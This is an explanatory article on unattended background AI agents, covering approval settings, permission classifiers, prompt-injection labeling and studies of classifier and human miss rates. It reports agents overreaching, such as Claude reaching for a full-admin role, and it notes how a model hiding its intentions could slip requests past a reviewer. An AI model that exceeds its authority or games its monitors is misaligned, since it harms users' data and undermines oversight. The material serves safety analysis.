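# AI agents that keep working after the user leaves: asking, waiting, interrupting and the risks of long unattended runs

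## What a background agent is and what changes when the user leaves

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. The program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or commands that edit a file or send an email. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again until it judges the task complete.

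A *background agent* is an AI agent that works on a server and continues after the user disconnects. A *run* is one execution of a task, from its start until it finishes, fails or is stopped. A run is *unattended* when nobody is watching it, though someone may still be reachable. In many runs, a person types an instruction and then leaves. Others start with nobody present, in response to a *trigger*, which can be a set time, an event such as an incoming email, or a call from another program.

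A background agent can run for any length of time. Even a five-minute run qualifies if the user closed the window after the first minute. The related term "long-running agent" has at least three meanings, which *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes: a model that can reason through many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent with a lasting identity and memory. A background agent may fit all of these meanings or none.

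Several large companies offered such agents to customers in 2026. On April 22, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a whole team can share and that run on a schedule or on request from Slack. Google's Gemini Spark reached its first US subscribers in late May, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini Spark* (2026). It keeps working with the laptop closed or the phone locked, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). On September 29, OpenAI added Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Microsoft's Autopilot, which handles follow-ups and recurring office tasks, began to reach early-access customers on November 17, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). Anthropic's cloud scheduled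 tasks, in research preview in November, let a user save an instruction once and have a server carry it out whenever a trigger fires.

### The life of a run

Background agents usually start on a schedule or in response to a routine event. A Claude scheduled task can run at set times (at most once an hour), when another program sends a message to the task's own web address, or when something happens on GitHub, the site where programmers store and review code. The equivalent feature in ChatGPT can respond to a new Gmail message from a particular sender or a new message in a Slack channel, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

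When the trigger fires, the server loads what the agent needs to begin, which varies by design. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* describes agents that persist for weeks or months. When an event wakes an agent, the platform reads the agent's stored data from a database and gives the agent the event. A Claude scheduled task usually opens a new session each time, with a fresh copy of the code and the saved instruction, so two updates to one proposed code change produce two independent sessions. Anthropic therefore tells users to write a self-contained instruction that specifies what success looks like.

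Then the loop of model and tools begins. A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so on every round the surrounding program sends it the instruction, the steps so far and the latest result. The most text a model can take in at once is its *context window*. A long run exceeds this limit, so the program has to drop or summarize the older text.

As the loop runs, the program saves *checkpoints*, which are states that the run can resume from or that someone can return it to. A checkpoint can be as simple as a list of steps with the finished ones marked. Cloudflare's example is an agent that manages a software project. Its program saves one checkpoint after gathering the materials for a task and another after doing the task, before it updates the project's records.

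After that the run sleeps, waits or ends. Cloudflare's platform unloads an idle agent from memory after about two minutes. If the project agent needs a batch of automated tests that takes 20 minutes, it starts the tests, records the job's number and shuts down until the results arrive and wake it. It can wait hours or days for a person's answer in the same way. Cloudflare says such an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". This keeps computing costs low, because if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment.

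Waking the agent is the difficult part, because the model's line of reasoning is no longer in memory. The program can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but makes the model process all of it again. It can save a short note before the agent sleeps, saying what the agent was waiting for and what to do with each possible result. Or it can rely on a written plan, which might show that the agent is on step 3 of 7, that the step was to run the tests, and that the result has just come in. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust option.

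Any short version can leave out something that matters, though. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. The company's hosted service therefore keeps a complete log outside the context window, and the program can fetch earlier passages from it. Even a complete log can be out of date by the time the agent resumes. Osmani describes agents that pause for an approval and resume in "a slightly different world", and recommends platforms that preserve the agent's full state during the pause. This doesn't prevent changes outside the agent, such as a colleague editing a file it was working on.

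*Background execution*, from the manual for Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, lists four final states for a run: completed, failed, aborted and expired. A run counts as expired when its heartbeat, a signal that the server refreshes while work continues, has gone stale. These labels don't measure the quality of the work. Similarly, a Claude scheduled task counts as "succeeded" if its session ended without a reported failure, even if Claude could not do what the instruction described.

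### Closed laptops and crashed servers

A background agent runs on a server and the user's laptop only displays the run, so closing the laptop doesn't end it. In Genkit's implementation, the user's device submits the work with a request to detach. The server saves a "pending" record, returns an identifier for it, and continues the work. The device can then disconnect, and anyone with the identifier and the right access can look up the record later, even from another machine. Genkit therefore has two commands that a user could easily confuse. One stops the device from reading the agent's output but lets the server finish the work, and the other cancels the work on the server.

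A server crash is more serious, and how much it erases depends on what the program had saved. On Cloudflare's platform, a crash erases anything that existed only in working memory, including variables, running timers and open requests to other services. Whatever the program wrote to the database survives, including schedules and checkpoints. Osmani describes an agent that processes 200 documents over four hours and hits an error on document 201. Without a checkpoint, it starts again from the first document. Osmani recommends saving after a set number of units of work, rather than after every step or only at the end.

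The first version of Anthropic's agent service used a single container, a sealed-off environment on a server, to hold the session log, the program that calls the model, and the workspace where the model's code runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls this a common choice. When a container failed, the session was lost, so the engineers separated the three parts. Now, if the workspace fails, the calling program receives an error and passes it to Claude like any other tool result. If Claude tries again, the program can set up a new workspace. If the calling program fails, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

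Recovery of this kind restores the agent but doesn't undo what it did in the outside world, such as sending an email or deleting a record. If the server crashes after an action but before the next checkpoint, the restarted run has no record of the action and may repeat it. For example, if the last checkpoint of Cloudflare's project agent dates from before the work, its recovery code runs the task again from the beginning. This is harmless if the task is research but bad if it is sending an invoice. For jobs that start on an outside request, Cloudflare offers a partial remedy. A unique key attached to the request lets the server recognize a repeat and avoid starting the job twice. Beyond that, the developer has to decide what recovery should mean for each kind of task.

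### What the absent user no longer does

A user at the screen provides a good deal of supervision that nobody has to design. If the agent opens the wrong folder, they see it and say so. If it asks which of two files they meant, they answer in seconds, so asking barely delays the work. If it starts to do something alarming, they press stop.

Oversight weakens once the user leaves. The log still records every step, but the user reads it only after the agent has acted. Answers take orders of magnitude longer, and Cloudflare tells developers to expect human approvals to take hours to days. Stopping the run used to take one step, but now someone must first learn that something is wrong and then get a cancel command to the server. Checking a phone may not reveal the problem. Dots display their activity as in progress, scheduled or completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on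 AI agents that are always watching*, and "in progress" looks the same whether the work is going well or badly.

The user can usually still be reached after leaving, and current products rely on this. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) shows the agent filling in an expense claim from receipts in the user's inbox, then checking with the user before submitting it. An *escalation* is when the agent passes a decision to a person. It can be a *clarification question*, which the agent sends to learn something about what the user wants, or an *approval request*, which it sends to get permission for a particular action, such as submitting the expense claim. Either one is a *waiting question* from when the agent sends it until somebody answers.

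### Three gaps and four responses

Suppose that on a Friday evening a sales manager tells a background agent to merge the duplicate records in the company's customer database by Monday morning, then leaves for the weekend. The agent soon finds two records for the same customer with different billing addresses and does not know which is right (*missing information*). The manager also did not say whether the agent may delete the record left over after each merge (*missing authority*). On Saturday the agent's login expires, and it can no longer read or change the database (*missing access*).

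These gaps should be kept separate because they have different remedies. An agent can sometimes find missing information without asking anyone. For example, a recent invoice may show which address is current. But research can't give the agent authority, so it may be certain that the leftover record is worthless and still not have permission to delete it. Several products make this distinction. Anthropic treats the saved instruction of a scheduled task as the assignment, but not as consent to actions that need approval during the run, since nobody is there to consent when the task starts. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's Dots need the user's explicit consent before they permanently delete data.

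Missing access is a different problem because the manager's approval can't fix it. If the agent's login to the database has expired, somebody has to sign in again. The agent could also exceed its authority to get back in, for example by using a colleague's password it found in a shared document.

If the user's GitHub connection has lapsed when one of Claude's scheduled tasks is due, the task skips its runs until the user reconnects. If the user hasn't reconnected after 72 hours, the task turns itself off. Under a similar rule, a customer-records task that lost its login at noon on Saturday would stay switched on until noon on Tuesday, but the merging would still be unfinished when the Monday deadline passed.

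An agent that meets a gap can respond in four broad ways. It can *decide and continue*, taking the address from the more recently updated record, keeping a copy of the other and noting the choice. It can *ask and wait*, sending the manager a question and doing nothing until the reply. It can *ask and continue with independent work*, doing the parts of the task that do not depend on the answer. Here it would merge the pairs whose details agree, keep every leftover record and set the disputed pairs aside. Or it can *stop* and report what it did and what remains.

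The best response to a gap depends on the circumstances. An agent can reasonably choose an address itself and continue if someone can easily change it back. It shouldn't decide for itself that it may delete records, because that means taking a permission nobody gave it. Asking and waiting keeps the data safe, but the agent could lose the whole weekend if the manager doesn't read the question until Monday. Doing work that doesn't depend on the answer often keeps the data safe without losing that time, but such work has to exist. If the agent doesn't know which of two databases the company regards as the master copy, every merge depends on the answer. If its login expires, it might still draft a list of proposed merges from data it has already read, but after that it can only wait or stop. Stopping is also right if the task itself turns out to be mistaken, for instance if the "duplicates" are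 separate branches of one firm that need separate invoices.

The gaps also differ in how easily the manager could have closed them on Friday. Nobody could have foreseen every conflicting address, but a check might have shown that the login was about to expire. The question about deletion was predictable from the word "merge", and one more sentence in the instruction, such as "archive the leftovers and delete nothing", would have settled it.

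## What the agent is allowed to do before anyone leaves

An instruction such as "archive the leftovers and delete nothing" works only if the model follows it. Much of what an agent can do depends instead on settings that other software enforces regardless of what the model decides. These settings determine which services the agent can open, whose account it uses there, which actions need a person's approval and how much the work may cost. Before the run starts, someone has to choose them or accept the defaults, which vary considerably between products.

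### What a stored instruction can authorize

Claude carries out a scheduled task's saved instruction without the caution it would apply to a web page it opened partway through the work. The instruction assigns the task but does not count as consent to actions during the run. Anthropic reasons that the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the text earlier.

In a live conversation, an agent that wants to delete 40 files can list them, and when the user types "yes", the answer refers to those 40 files. An instruction saved in March that ends with "you have my permission to delete whatever you need to" is different, because its author hadn't seen the files, and some of them may not have existed yet. A nightly task would repeat the same sentence every night about different files. The agent could ask a user who was present whether the old permission covers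 tonight's files, but if nobody is there, software that accepts the sentence as consent would let the agent delete them.

Another reason for the rule is that Claude can create scheduled tasks itself when a user describes one in a chat. If stored text counted as consent, an agent could save an instruction in one session that approved its own actions in another.

The rule applies only to actions that need approval and doesn't specify which ones do. Most of these runs leave that decision to a permission classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver. Claude may therefore post a message that no person has approved.

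A stored instruction can also make a run more exposed to outsiders. A program that starts a Claude task must send a secret token, and it can attach text such as an error report. Claude receives this text labeled as untrusted data, with a direction not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved instruction allows that. The label defends against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an agent will read. Anyone who obtains a leaked token can start runs of that one task, but the text they attach gets the same label.

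Many useful tasks require relaxing this protection a little. Anthropic gives the example of telling the agent to investigate the alert described in the attached text. This is much safer than telling it to do whatever the attached text asks, which would give anyone with a leaked token most of the agent's powers.

OpenAI also separates instructions from access. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent's instructions don't give it access to any app. The person who builds the agent has to add the app as well. When someone shares a ChatGPT scheduled task, the recipient gets the instructions and the schedule, but the copy runs with the recipient's accounts and permissions.

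### Services, addresses and accounts

A *connector* lets an agent read from or write to an outside service such as email or a code host. A new Claude scheduled task includes all of the user's connectors by default, and Claude can use them to write as well as read. A task set up to label bug reports might therefore also be able to send Slack messages from the user's account. Removing the Slack connector prevents this, but a task that reads bug reports from Slack needs the connector and usually keeps the ability to post.

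A separate network setting controls which addresses the agent's code can contact directly. By default, a Claude run can reach a fixed list of sites that software developers commonly need, including public code libraries and cloud providers. Requests to other addresses fail, so the agent's code can't upload a customer list to an unknown website. An address on the list isn't necessarily a safe destination, though, because anyone can rent storage from a large cloud provider. Connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and isn't restricted by the list, so a run may still be able to email someone whose website it can't open.

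An agent that uses a connector acts from somebody's account. A Claude scheduled task uses the accounts of the person who created it, so its code changes carry that person's GitHub name and its messages come from their Slack account. The agent can't open a folder that its user can't open. However, few tasks need all of the user's permissions, and a colleague who gets a message can't tell from the sender's name whether a person wrote it.

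People who run one of OpenAI's workspace agents can each sign in to apps as themselves, or they can all share one connection that belongs to the agent. In Slack, every app the agent uses needs a shared connection. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (April 2026) says this is because Slack can't pause a run while the person who called on the agent signs in.

If the builder shares a connection to a personal account, anyone in the Slack channel may be able to read the builder's files or act in the builder's name by asking the agent. OpenAI recommends a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person, with only the access that the job needs. In August it introduced such accounts for its coding agent, Codex, with access tokens for scheduled jobs, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

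Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, has the same problem with its event triggers. *Add an event trigger* states that only the agent maker's account can authenticate a trigger, and a Microsoft training page adds that event triggers use the maker's credentials for all authentication. One of the page's examples is an agent that welcomes new employees and sets up their access when someone adds them to a database. Anyone who can add a row to that database can set off actions under the maker's permissions, perhaps including some they couldn't perform themselves.

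### Limits within a permitted service

Some settings limit what an agent can do inside a service it has access to. On GitHub, programmers make changes on *branches*, which are parallel versions of a project, and merge them into the main version after review. Claude puts its work on a branch whose name starts with "claude/", unless the stored instruction specifies a different one. For a stricter limit, a user can turn on branch protection, which makes GitHub reject changes that break the rules set for a particular branch.

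GitHub applies those branch protection rules according to the access that the user connected. If the user is an administrator who can bypass a rule, the rule doesn't stop the agent either. Administrators can avoid this by connecting an account with fewer rights. Branch protection doesn't affect the quality of what Claude writes on its own branch.

OpenAI lets builders of workspace agents limit the *parameters* of an action, which are the details the agent fills in, such as the recipient of an email. The builder describes the limit in plain language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it. A rule might let the agent send email only to addresses at the company's domain, or read only one particular document. According to OpenAI, administrators can set such limits for every agent in the organization.

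These rules restrict what the agent can request, but they don't filter what comes back. In OpenAI's example, a builder forbids the agent to search email for the word "confidential". A search for a client's name is still allowed, and the results can include an email with "confidential" in it. The rule about recipients keeps email inside the company, but the agent could still send the whole staff a file that only the finance team should see.

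### Default approval settings

By default, OpenAI's workspace agents need a person's approval for *write actions*, which are actions that change something, such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. Depending on the app, the builder can change this setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask" or choose which write actions need approval.

The default, "Always ask", is awkward for work nobody is watching. One of the agents OpenAI described at the launch pulls data every Friday, makes charts and shares a report with the team. If sharing the report counts as a write action, the default would leave it unsent until somebody approved it. Builders therefore have a strong reason to choose "Never ask", which removes the check from every write action in that app, including any deletions. A custom setting is safer because the agent could post the report without asking but would still need approval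 to delete a file. The builder could also add a rule that limits posting to one channel.

Colleagues with editing rights can change these settings after the agent's owner has tested them, by configuring supported apps and publishing a new version. But while an agent is active in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps.

Anthropic's default is, on paper, less strict than OpenAI's. The creator of a Claude scheduled task doesn't choose how approvals work, and a new run normally starts with the permission classifier checking actions. Some actions still wait for a person, but routine ones can go ahead overnight. In practice, the comparison depends on how many builders turn off OpenAI's default, because a workspace agent set to "Never ask" has no approval step for the write actions that setting covers, whereas Claude's classifier can still block such actions.

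OpenAI's defaults also differ between products. When ChatGPT itself uses a connected app in a business workspace, the default since June 2026 has been "Important actions", according to OpenAI. Under this setting, ChatGPT can read from the app without asking, but it asks before an action that could have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Workspace agents have separate settings, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting plugins and apps in ChatGPT*, so an administrator has to check both.

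The same guide separates approving an action from signing in to an account. Connecting a mailbox gives ChatGPT the access it needs to send email but doesn't approve any particular message. OpenAI's safety protections can also block some requests without prompting anyone, even when there is a saved approval.

### Spending limits

If an agent repeats a failing step all night, every attempt costs money. Since July, Enterprise customers have paid for workspace agent runs according to how much text the model reads and writes, rather than paying a fixed fee, so it is hard to know the price of a run in advance.

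In April, OpenAI reported that companies could limit spending across a workspace or by role, but could not set a budget cap or an alert for a single agent. That does not appear to have changed by October. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes monthly limits for individual users, which a company can set by group or one by one, and a separate cap for the whole workspace. It lists no limits for individual agents. The release notes from June to October list several new spending controls, but no cap per agent.

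The existing spending limits are looser than they may sound. A task that starts below a user's limit can finish slightly above it, and alerts don't stop the spending. In workspaces that pay with credits, extra usage has no default limit once the shared credits run out.

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio administrators can set a monthly limit for any agent, see which agents are near or over their limits, and turn an agent off. The limits keep one faulty agent from using up the budget for the others.

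Claude's scheduled tasks use the same subscription allowance as their owner's other work, so a wasteful task can use it up before the owner needs it. Anthropic then rejects further runs until the allowance resets, unless the organization has turned on paid extra usage. Anthropic also limits how many runs can start in an hour. This prevents a burst of GitHub events from starting thousands of sessions, but Anthropic drops any events above the limit, so a code change might never be reviewed.

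No spending limit protects against a cheap mistake. Deleting 10,000 records may take a single command.

### The customer records again

Suppose the sales manager's company sets up the weekend job as an OpenAI workspace agent, and the customer database has 300 pairs of duplicates. Under the default setting, the agent stops at its first merge on Friday evening to wait for approval, and if nobody looks until Monday, it will have merged nothing. The "Never ask" setting would let it work all weekend, but would also let it delete the leftover records if the connector offers deletion. If the connector treats updating, archiving and deleting as separate actions, a custom setting can let the agent update and archive records freely but require approval to delete them.

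A service account without delete permission is a stronger protection, because the database would reject the deletion regardless of the approval setting. With the manager's own login, the agent could delete whatever the manager can. However, somebody has to create the service account before the weekend, and its login, like any other, can expire on Saturday.

The wording of the instruction also matters. "Archive the leftovers and delete nothing" requires no extra permission. Under the rule for Claude's scheduled tasks, "Delete the leftovers, I approve" would direct the agent to attempt the deletion, but it would not count as approval if the deletion needed it.

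The two conflicting billing addresses are harder to settle in advance. The agent needs access to the invoicing system to check them against a recent invoice, but the builder can make that access read-only so that the agent can't change any invoices. If the database connector supports it, a rule could also stop the agent from changing billing addresses at all. The agent would then set the conflicting pairs aside for Monday, which is safer but leaves more work for the manager.

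A spending limit would keep down the cost of the weekend run, but it could also stop the job after 180 merges. It would not prevent a mistaken merge. If two "duplicates" are really separate branches of one firm, the agent can combine them without breaking any of these limits, because the company gave it permission to update customer records.

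## Who approves an action: people and automatic checks

A reviewer who checks each action before it runs might stop the agent from merging two separate branches of one firm. The reviewer can be a permission classifier or a person who answers approval requests. For either one, the *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions it stops. Most of the evidence on both rates comes from coding agents, which may ask a programmer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

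### Why people can't approve every step

The simplest problem with manual approval is delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where commands can't affect anything outside it. The other 720 needed to go beyond the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. If a person took ten minutes on average to answer, the agent would spend 120 hours waiting.

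After many requests, users who stay at the screen stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called *approval fatigue*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The settings they choose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either switched the checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

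Approval prompts often give people little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

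Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes are not much more careful than others when they approve its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%).

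These self-reports come from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and they don't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. But they give little reason to think that more warnings would solve approval fatigue. The survey also found that developers who gave their agents more independence tended to check approval requests less, so close review generally didn't make up for the extra freedom.

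### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic measured the problem directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

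The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The permission classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 and still let 110 through.

Testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If a sales manager approved 300 merges one at a time, 250 of those approvals would come after the first 50 prompts. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the decline may reflect the kind of person who gets through 50 prompts quickly.

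The 13.6% rate may not apply to people in general. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic reported no false-block rate for this experiment, which matters because a reviewer can catch many dangerous commands by blocking too much.

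People did far better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

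This was easier than the testers' job because every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. There were also only 18 prompts, more than a third of them were overreach, and participants had no task besides supervising. The actions were mild, so an approval wasn't always a lapse, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

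In Yan's second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants then approved those seven 46% of the time, so this group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

### Plans and standing rules

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing any files. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage when the decision is about what they want, though the two figures don't measure the same skill. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and rejecting 3% of commands could be about right if nearly all are harmless.

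Plans suit background agents because the user can review one before leaving. If the agent proposed to merge every pair of records with the same company name, the sales manager might remember that some customers have several branches. The manager would be much less likely to remember this when asked to approve the 140th merge of two similar records. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code manual, a user can approve a plan and leave approval of the individual steps to the classifier in a single choice. However, a plan can't cover what the agent discovers after the user has left.

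People can also decide in advance by setting standing rules, but they may leave most decisions for later. Yan's third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information) before the simulated day began. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Choosing "ask" creates another problem in an unattended run, because it postpones the decision until the user is away.

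### How the permission classifier works

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most approval requests with a classifier. It became the default for new sessions on most plans in August. Each action goes through a fixed series of steps until one produces a decision.

The user's own rules come first, and can allow particular actions, refuse them, or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most powerful commands skip the review.

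Next, most actions that only read information and most edits to files inside the project folder go ahead. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits through version control, the software that records every change to a project. Edits to certain protected files still go to the classifier.

Nearly everything else reaches the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In the design Anthropic described in March, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word verdict. An action runs if the filter allows it. When the filter flags an action, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so this slower check runs only occasionally.

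The classifier receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't argue it into a bad decision. Tool results are also withheld, to keep hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans those results and warns Claude of possible prompt injection. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results, the classifier got worse at catching overreach.

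The drawback of this design is that the classifier lacks facts. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts. For instance, before Claude runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

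With these inputs, the classifier has to decide whether the user authorized the action, not just whether it relates to the user's goal. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier caught Claude trying to use a role with full administrative control after an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data.

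The classifier also treats limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as reasons to block. This protection can lapse in a long run, because the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time and the program may have dropped that message to make room. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason, usually the name of the rule the action broke, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the run has nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working.

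OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex relies more on the sandbox. A separate agent reviews only Codex's requests to go beyond the sandbox. In the example of 10,000 actions, this reviewer checked 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, which reduced interruptions from 720 to three. However, the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

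### Error rates over a long run

In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and it missed 17% of them.

Suppose a long run consists of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would on average block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, and miss about 1.7 dangerous ones. Most blocked actions would be harmless, which is one reason Claude looks for another route after a block instead of ending the run.

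The fast filter alone had a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. In the same example, it would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 of the 10 dangerous ones. Adding the reasoned check removes roughly 810 of those false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. A person who caught only 13.6%, like the testers, would miss between 8 and 9 of the 10.

The figure of 1.7 is a rough estimate. With only 52 cases, sampling error means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, or roughly one to three misses in this example. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

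In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly took something as consent to the action. For example, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The current manual requires an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch Claude would overwrite.

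Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks and arguably a step back for people who reviewed every action carefully. The August experiment is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people review carefully, at least after dozens of prompts. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is easier if the classifier handles the routine requests.

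### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm means something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

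These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then be found in about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. Ruling this out would require the actual flagging rates.

The users also chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison is still useful because, unlike the tester study, it covers people's real projects.

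### An outside test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in April and report a much less favorable number in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 requests for routine system administration tasks: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and clearing stored files. The general aim was always clear, but many requests left the exact target or scope open. A user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs have similar names and some belong to colleagues.

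For each request, a fixed rule determined which items Claude was authorized to touch. Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond that authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked about 20% of the harmless actions. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

| Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate |
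|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach by Claude | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted, clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic overreach by Codex | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unauthorized actions after often ambiguous requests | 81% |

Only a small part of the gap comes from what each test counted. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, and auto mode allows edits to such files without review. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and the 51 of them that were unauthorized all counted as misses. Even among the unauthorized actions that it did review, the classifier missed 70.3%.

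The difficulty of the cases matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. To catch a mistake, a reviewer would have to know that one job belonged to the user and a nearly identical one didn't. The classifier doesn't receive the results of Claude's searches, so it often lacks that information. By contrast, anyone can see that a command to publish a company's passwords is dangerous.

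Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% and doesn't contradict it. They stress-tested one model, with one run per request, on a version of auto mode that Anthropic has since changed. A language model judged whether each action was authorized, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Anthropic had already warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when Claude lacked context about its surroundings.

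The test doesn't clearly support advising users to word their requests more precisely. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit wording and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

How well an automatic check works in a particular run depends on how closely the wrong actions resemble the right ones. In the customer database, wrongly merging two branches of one firm uses the same command as merging two true duplicates. Only the records differ, and a classifier like Anthropic's doesn't see them. The 81% may be a better guide for this job than the 17%, although neither test included anything quite like it.

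### Who should test the classifier

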